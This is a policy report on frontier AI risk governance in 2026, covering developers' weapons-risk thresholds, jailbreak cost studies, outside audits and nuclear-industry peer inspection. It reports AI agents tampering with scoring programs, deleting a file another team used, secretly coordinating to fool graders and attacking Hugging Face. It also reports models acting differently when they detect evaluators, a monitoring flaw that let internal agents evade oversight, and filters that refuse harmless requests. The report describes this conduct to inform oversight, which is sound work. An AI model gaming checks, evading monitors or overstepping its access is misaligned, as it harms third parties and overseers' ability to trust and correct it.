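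Anthropic relied mainly on human judgement. Biologists who planned catastrophic scenarios with the model rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert a meaningful amount of time. None of the company's experts has yet given a model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. The experts caught quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses that the model had guessed. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but objects that the judgement depends on so few people, with only three rating the model's help with chemical weapons.

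Neither method is clearly better. OpenAI's tests produce numbers that anyone can check against a pass mark, but predicting mutations in a human protein is very different from making a weapon. Experts can judge the whole task, but it is hard to say in advance what rating would be too high. Mowshowitz made this complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November, when Anthropic placed its next model, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2 as well. He agreed with the decision but wanted to know what number would have changed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5, though no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. OpenAI's November model seems to have changed just as gradually. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes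 and no distinct jump in biological ability.

### Two hacking models, two release decisions

In September, two companies also made different decisions about releasing models that are good at hacking. Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity means it can find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it broadly, with stronger safeguards and a separate access programme for trusted security users. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its strongest model yet at hacking and limited direct access to vetted people and organisations. It released Fable 5.1 to the public, with filters that also block some harmless requests. Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin while it worked on making the filters more accurate.

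The contrast is real but smaller than it first appears, because both companies sold a guarded version to everyone and ran a programme for vetted users. The formal ratings had surprisingly little to do with the outcome. OpenAI put its model on general sale despite giving it the highest danger rating it has, while Anthropic, which reports its hacking tests separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations, held back the less guarded version.

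It is also hard to tell which developer's caution better matched the danger. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to break in. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how Astra compares with Mythos 5.1.

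### What outside tests found

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory test of what the lower thresholds describe. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks.

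Those percentages amount to four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than those of September 2026. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that high scores on written virology questions translate into laboratory skill, the lack of which OpenAI considers one of the main obstacles for a novice. If the result still holds, both companies have raised the alarm early, which is expensive but safer than raising it late. Models may help more with planning. In an exercise that Anthropic commissioned on protecting crops from an engineered disease, seven of nine participants said they could not have finished without the model.

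Developers' safeguards differ more in strength than their thresholds do in wording. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get each of four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. xAI sets a limit on the share of restricted questions a model answers, but such a limit offers little protection against someone who has found a method that works every time.

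The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a similar test. Attackers seeking help with biological weapons got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra in 2.9 percent of attempts and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 6.2 percent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 24 tries against the first model and 11 against the second.

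Gray Swan also measured how often AI agents cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. It ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
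|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. But the three Google models range from 8 to 63 percent, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that open models from Nvidia and from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Readers should know that Gray Swan has also tested models in collaboration with OpenAI, whose models ranked best, though this does not discredit the results.

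Another outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, got worse results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in July and all five cheated. Both testers' findings can be right, because they used different tasks and whether a model ever cheats is a different question from how often it does. When outside testers choose their own tests, their results are hard to compare, just as the developers' are.

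### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement would be dangerous even if every developer cared only about the public good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take a risky step alone, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, so the group takes the step more often than it should.

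Suppose that a type of model is unsafe and that each of five developers independently has a 10 percent chance of judging it safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. The chance that at least one releases the model is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 percent.

If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a risk, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent. With ten developers, it is 65 percent. To bring the figure for five developers down to 10 percent, each would have to cut its own error rate to about 2 percent. This calculation does not assume a race, so it supports common rules even for someone who thinks that competition does no harm.

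In practice, the developers' errors are correlated. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the virology test and a Dyno Therapeutics test on the protein shell of a virus common in gene therapy. A blind spot in either test could mislead both companies. If all five developers share a single judgement, right or wrong, with probability r, and otherwise judge independently, the chance of at least one unsafe release is 0.1r + 0.41(1 − r).

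| r | At least one developer releases | All five release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The expected number of unsafe releases is one half in every row. Correlation makes failures rarer but larger.

Competition can also correlate developers' mistakes in a worse way. If every developer had an exception like OpenAI's for when rivals are careless, a first mistake would be as likely as when developers judge risk separately, and the others might then repeat it.

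Bostrom and colleagues suggest that when people judge the same risk differently, each should be reluctant to act against the rest of the group. They could pool their evidence, defer to a joint decision, or discount their own optimism, as a sensible auction bidder does because the winner is often whoever overestimated the prize. A developer about to release something that four rivals have not released should consider whether they know of a danger. But it is hard to tell, because they may simply not have finished building the model.

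### What separate judgements cost

The public's exposure to deliberate misuse depends largely on the least cautious developer. A person who wants help with a weapon will look for a model that gives it, so strict safeguards on four models achieve little if a fifth is nearly as capable and its safeguards can be broken for $300.

Cautious companies make their own products less useful. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 trails Mythos 5.1 by 5.1 points on a programming benchmark because the hacking filters interfered with unrelated tasks. To reduce false alarms, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in August so that they blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests, though they still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). These figures do not show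 how many sales Anthropic lost, but a biologist had good reason to try a competitor if the model kept refusing ordinary questions.

Buyers and regulators also struggle to compare results, even when two companies name the same test. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, each company's scores on the hacking test CyScenarioBench come from different tasks. Safeguards change after release, too. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to 542 biology prompts over time. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering the harmless prompts rose from about 37 to 57 percent, so a system card from launch day would no longer have described it correctly. Banking supervisors face a similar problem with comparison, because banks using their own models have produced different risk estimates for identical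 portfolios.

The companies also duplicate one another's work. Each recruits scarce biosecurity experts, and each builds or buys its own tests. OpenAI's 14 advisers and Anthropic's panel of reviewers might have produced a better standard together than either did alone.

### The case for several standards

If all five developers followed one shared standard with a 10 percent error rate, an unsafe model would get through about a quarter as often as under five separate judgements. But when the standard failed, it would fail for all five developers, and there might be nobody running a different test that could reveal the error. Something similar happened in aviation when foreign authorities accepted one certifier's mistaken approval of an aircraft.

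Developers sometimes find flaws in the tests they use. OpenAI has retired a test of whether a model can pick out proteins that bind to a target, partly because some interim versions of its model inferred from a variable name in the test software that each question had exactly one right answer. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can evade the screening of DNA orders, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the DNA would work. If either test had been the world's official measure, every developer would have relied on it until somebody found the flaw, and perhaps for a few years longer while governments agreed on a replacement.

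A shared standard can also be too strict. Suppose a model is safe and each developer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly holding it back. If five developers judge independently, the chance that none releases it is 1 in 100,000. Under a single standard with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 10. Holding the model back would be a serious loss if it would have sped up the search for new medicines.

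Which error matters more depends on how the harm spreads. One careless release may be enough to help someone build a biological weapon, so the 41 percent is the more worrying figure for that risk. When an agent cheats or deletes the wrong file, most of the harm falls on the customers who chose it, and they can switch to another model if it doesn't have the same fault. Common rules are therefore a better fit for biological weapons than for ordinary reliability.

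Some arrangements fall between a single standard and five developers who ignore one another. Different tests are most valuable when they feed into one decision that binds everyone. Suppose five evaluators use different tests, each has a 10 percent error rate, and a release needs approval from at least three. If their errors are independent, the chance of approving an unsafe model falls to 0.9 percent, and so does the chance of blocking a safe one. If they share a single judgement half the time, each figure rises to about 5 percent, which is about half the error rate of the single standard.

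FAR.AI proposes a more modest minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences some developers already use. Companies could still disagree about how dangerous their models are, but those with the weakest safeguards, which an attacker would look for first, would have to improve them.

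## Outside evaluators: their access, their findings and the companies' responses

Anyone who can send questions to a model can learn something about its abilities and safeguards. Outsiders have a much harder time learning how the company's own staff use unreleased models, who responds when a monitoring system raises an alarm, or whether managers listen to their safety team. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described an audit that would cover such matters. They wrote that audits of this kind did not yet exist, apart from a few early trials of the weakest form.

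### What an audit would examine

The proposed audit covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each one, auditors would verify the company's claims and then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

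Auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A developer may have a well-guarded flagship product and a riskier internal tool that the auditors never see. It may loosen a filter after the audit without changing the model. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for instance when an agent carries out a harmful plan as a long series of harmless-looking steps. And a company may protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could steal the model and run it without any safeguards.

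This matters for the condition qF > 1 in the two-developer game, where q is the chance of catching a careless developer and F is the fine. Suppose one of a developer's ten systems is unsafe. An auditor who examines one at random has at most a 10 percent chance of finding the problem, so the fine would have to exceed 10, more than twice the highest payoff in the table. If the developer chooses which system the auditor sees, q may be close to zero, and hardly any fine would be large enough.

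Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of a company's chip use could reveal a training run that the company never mentioned. Interviews about who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, help an auditor decide how far to trust it. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

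### Four levels of assurance

No audit can check everything, so the same paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on a result. At the two lower levels, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss deliberate deception. The two higher levels are designed to catch deception as well.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
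|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, queried from outside; its written reasoning; some internal documents; a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of safety decisions; staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, long-running concealment |
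| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of every model; training data; all relevant decisions and messages | Elaborate deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all the company's infrastructure; its buildings and staff, at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding is useful, but it applies to only one system and soon goes out of date.

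At AAL-2 the auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, ask staff how decisions were made, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could report that the company followed its release procedure for a particular launch. They would also have a good chance of noticing if it had published only favourable results.

At AAL-3, several accredited auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company pays them. They could state that the company had not carried out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size. The authors concede that a very sceptical party would still not rely on this when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is designed for such a party. Separate teams would inspect the chips, make unannounced visits and offer rewards to whistleblowers, and the results might be strong enough to verify an agreement between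 the United States and China.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Its January forecast was that AAL-2 would become practicable by the middle of 2026, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, the last two only if serious investment began soon. Its very rough cost estimates, all affordable for a company that spends billions on chips, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

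Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI systems, so they would gain if companies bought more audits. The levels are still useful for measuring what evaluators do now.

### Access as a favour

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access any customer has. A few saw models early or got more information. They worked under confidential contracts, usually examined a model once, and seldom looked at how the company was run. Some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators often get little time, and that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

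The companies' own promises are just as loose, and none commits a company to giving a particular evaluator access to a particular release. Anthropic's policy provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's framework uses the same phrase, and OpenAI's provides for them "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body that frontier companies set up, likewise recommends outside assessment "where appropriate".

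*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how the companies, because they hold the data, logs and models, largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public learns and how to interpret the results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and classes 68 percent of them as internal, which leaves about 166. The same few outside organisations work with several developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. A trial with auditors of industrial plants suggests that who pays auditors affects what they report. Refusing developers' money removes only part of the problem, because an evaluator that takes no fee still needs an invitation to test the next model.

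*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

### What companies did with the findings

Better access would achieve little if companies ignored the results. The broadest evidence on whether they do comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, November 2026). It draws 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 reports on AI evaluations, which government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

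They classified 211 of the findings as adverse. An adverse finding had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible safety hazard that was credible by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. For each of the 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk, they then searched for what the company had done about it.

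An action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. For 154 of the 179 findings (86 percent), the authors found no response that was specific and proportionate to the risk.

Governments did not make up for this. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40, or about one in five, had some documented uptake in policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

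The definition behind the 86 percent is strict, so the figure covers more than the warnings that companies ignored. The 154 include any finding that a company answered with a general reassurance or a fix too small for the problem, and any that it fixed completely without crediting the evaluator. A company may fix a fault quietly because describing a new safeguard could help people get around it, because its lawyers object to anything that sounds like an admission, or because its own staff found the fault first. Sometimes the next version of the model no longer has the fault, and nobody can say which change removed it. A company may also have examined a finding and had good grounds for thinking it wrong.

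So 25 is the minimum number that companies acted on. If they had dealt with half of the other 154 without saying so publicly, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57 percent, and the public record would be the same. The 25 could also overstate how many problems were fixed, because a company can announce a mitigation that does not work.

The figures do show that a regulator, customer or rival reading the public record usually cannot tell a developer that quietly repairs its faults from one that does nothing. In the Stag Hunt version of the game, each developer is careful only if it is confident enough that the other is too, and a quiet repair adds nothing to that confidence. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up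 would make companies' responses more consistent. Casper also helped write the audit proposal and the paper on external access, so much of the case for outside evaluation comes from one fairly small circle of researchers.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, outsiders saw more of a frontier company's internal records than they usually do. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, and some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and began working together to fool the scoring system. About 1,200 agents took part, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently looking for clues about how the scoring worked.

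Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and methods in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra are on METR's staff, and Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. After they pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

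The return visits gave the investigators much more evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simpler and broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

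The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers as well. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although by its own account agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the questions a regulator would probably want answered first: how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and whether the planned repairs were adequate.

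Nearly all the inquiry's evidence came from OpenAI. Strict external verification requires evidence that the developer does not control, and the inquiry had little of it, though Hugging Face's own account matched OpenAI's evidence on when the attack ended. The inquiry was shorter than even an AAL-1 audit, but it examined its narrow subject in more depth than such an audit normally would.

The volume of material also weakened the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.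 One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that this method would fail completely if models were scheming together. The investigators more or less concede the point, and add that they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI.

OpenAI also had considerable control over what the investigators could publish. METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version of the report, and the investigators paraphrased others. They also revised the structure, emphasis and tone of the text in response to OpenAI's comments. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important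 to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where noted in the text.

Their report came out on 26 August together with OpenAI's own. It was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's document beforehand and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the investigators' work informed its analysis and that it had engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. As Platformer pointed out, no rule required OpenAI to publish this much or to give outsiders access.

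The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR proposes that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the right to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Its investigators had less access than this at OpenAI, where they could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and their agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

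### The dispute over METR's independence

Some White House officials and AI executives consider the established evaluators too close to the companies they would police, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has long worried about AI. One of the lead investigators in the Hugging Face case is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

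METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate, but used it for the investigation's analysis. The report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company and some of them experimenting with falsifying their own records, which suggests that the investigators were not trying to spare OpenAI embarrassment. Defenders of the evaluators add that the field has always been small and that former employees of frontier companies are well suited to judging what models can do.

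The investigators raise a more serious difficulty in a footnote. METR depends on good relations with companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. The pressure comes from the company's freedom to refuse access next time, so it would exist even if no investigator had ever met anyone at OpenAI. Only a right of access that does not depend on the company's consent would remove it, and several laws and bills would require audits. Henry Papadatos, director of the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' transparency was welcome but "only based on their goodwill", which he did not think sufficient.

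### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic, which would turn such visits into a standing arrangement. According to *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), the evaluators would work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and would have the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. These terms are better than those METR had at OpenAI, where the company could strike out any non-public information.

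Anthropic had already tried this on a small scale. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify traffic from internal agents, making it much less likely to monitor them. METR thought that hardly anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have spotted the flaw, which is a good argument for embedding evaluators in the company.

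Companies often resist deep access because they fear leaks. Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator working in a locked room on a company laptop is easier to supervise than a remote one, whose credentials must work over the internet and may be stolen. OpenAI's Sam Altman has since promised outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

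Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's view of the task was "extremely naive". He thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more useful to them than none. He also fears that evaluators with a badge and a desk will go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

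An evaluator who talks to engineers every day will understand the company better than one who reads files, but will also come to like some of the engineers. Charnock and colleagues' design gives evaluators access to meetings, interviews and messaging channels, which addresses the first of these two worries but worsens the second. Moving evaluators between companies every year or so might help, but they would have to learn a new company's systems each time, and the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring suggests that such knowledge is valuable. It may be better to have a second team, which never works on site, review the first team's reports.

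Chiodo and Edwards also object to the redactions. Chiodo believes that a company that reserves the right to withhold information in its first proposal has already lost the argument on safety. That seems too strong, since a full account of how to evade a company's monitoring would help attackers. Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Her objection is harder to answer, because a company could call almost any embarrassing detail proprietary. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluators, who would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Readers would then know when something important was missing, but they still could not see what it was.

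Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company would have to publish which recommendations it intended to follow and report its progress, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. Such reporting would supply, at least for embedded evaluations, much of the evidence that Casper and colleagues looked for and mostly did not find. The paper also mentions a clause that would let developers withdraw from an evaluation before anyone publishes the findings, as one way of reassuring them, but this would make the worst results the least likely to appear.

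Developers admit outside evaluators voluntarily, so the race to the bottom can occur here too. Evaluators may find something discreditable, and a court may later order them to hand over their records. A developer can avoid both risks by keeping evaluators out. Charnock and colleagues warn that these risks could make companies less willing to take part, or lead them to offer shallower access.

### Models that recognise their examiners

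Even an evaluator who has every document and is dealing with an honest company may get a misleading answer from the model. In *User awareness in frontier models* (August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues from the non-profit lab Transluce and elsewhere gave frontier models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. Some models behaved differently when the user seemed to be a well-known AI researcher or to belong to certain AI organisations. These models could report less confidence about their own behaviour, show less suspicion of potentially harmful requests, and reason more often before answering. The effects varied between models and between the people impersonated. According to Krywko, they were small on average.

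Models can sometimes identify their users easily. Some programming tools put the user's e-mail address into the text that the model reads, and models can recognise some authors by their writing style alone. An embedded evaluator who logs in with a company account may therefore be testing slightly different behaviour from what the public gets. The evaluator may overestimate how readily the model would help a stranger do harm if it is less cautious with researchers, or underestimate how often it makes mistakes for other users if it reasons more carefully for researchers.

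Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the effect harder to spot, and he said the field does not really know how to solve the problem. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt replies that reviewing random conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right. Evaluators could test under several invented identities and also sample ordinary use, and a large difference between the results would at least be a reason not to trust the tests.

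### Too few auditors

Few people are available to do this work. METR's pilot at Anthropic employed one person, and the inquiry at OpenAI employed three. Permanent teams of six at five companies would need thirty specialists who understand training, security and monitoring and have no stake in the companies they examine. Chiodo would ask for more, because he thinks an audit team can't audit a role it doesn't include and so has to match the development team role for role. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluation organisations may have to move staff from testing new models before release, though growing demand should eventually attract more people.

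The shortage of experts also makes it harder for auditors to be independent. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for a frontier company or might like to. Cooling-off periods, which keep people from moving directly between a company and its auditor, reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink the pool of potential auditors. US law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work with a bank they supervised. An AI expert who spent that long away from frontier models would return with partly outdated knowledge. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could assemble specialists from several organisations, which would spread the existing expertise further without increasing the number of experts.

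More auditors with wider access do not guarantee a useful result, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva warn in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. An effective assessment therefore has to start from how harm occurs and whom it affects, and companies must not be able to use a certificate to shield themselves.

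A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An audit of frontier AI could fail in the same way if it covered only the released model, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test and most were copies of a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

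## Nuclear power: operators inspecting one another

American nuclear operators deal with the shortage of qualified inspectors by lending one another staff. The practice dates from 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That year, prompted in part by a presidential commission, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects all of them. It has 22 members, including every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts 94 such reactors at 54 sites.

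### Why one accident harmed every operator

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how bad safety practices were before the accident and how INPO helped to change them. The title refers to the operators' belief that the public and the government would judge them together. A careful utility could be kept from building its next reactor because of a careless one a thousand miles away, so it had a selfish reason to care how the other was run. The effect also crosses borders. Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) notes that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan led Germany to phase out nuclear power.

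Companies that share a reputation gain from fixing the worst plant, but they can also gain from keeping its problems secret. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recounts that after the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other operators pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did so out of court.

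Shared financial liability had not been enough to make the operators inspect one another. Since 1975, American law has required them all to contribute if damages from an accident anywhere in the country exceed the first layer of insurance. But they would pay only after an accident, and Trout observes that they created no effective joint body until an accident had happened.

### From inspection to sanction

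INPO describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

INPO and its members write standards that often go beyond what the law requires. Plants send INPO operating data every month, and an INPO employee responsible for about six plants looks for early signs of decline. A team visits each plant roughly every two years. Full reviews by 18 to 25 experts alternate with visits by smaller teams, whose size depends on the plant's record. The inspectors watch crews handle simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, training, radiation protection and how managers lead.

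Peer inspection takes a lot of people. INPO has about 375 staff, some of them on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and it expected the industry to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Its budget is about $110 million a year, or more than $1 million for each American reactor.

After a visit, the team scores the plant from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the company's chief executive. It often includes hunches that the inspectors cannot yet support with evidence. The company may not pass the report to outsiders or use it to gain a competitive advantage, and INPO does not share the details with other members. INPO argues that plant staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could use what they said. Because of this secrecy, the public cannot find out which plants score badly.

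A company's head office can still compare its plants' performance data with the whole industry's, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The companies' chief executives also meet at an annual INPO conference. A chief executive who ignores INPO's findings can expect to hear from INPO's chief executive, and may have to appear before INPO's board, which consists mainly of the heads of other utilities. Trout writes that INPO relies mostly on this kind of peer pressure.

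If pressure fails, INPO can approach the company's directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. Suspension is a serious threat because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders, requires them to belong to INPO. NEIL also receives INPO's inspection reports and uses them when setting premiums.

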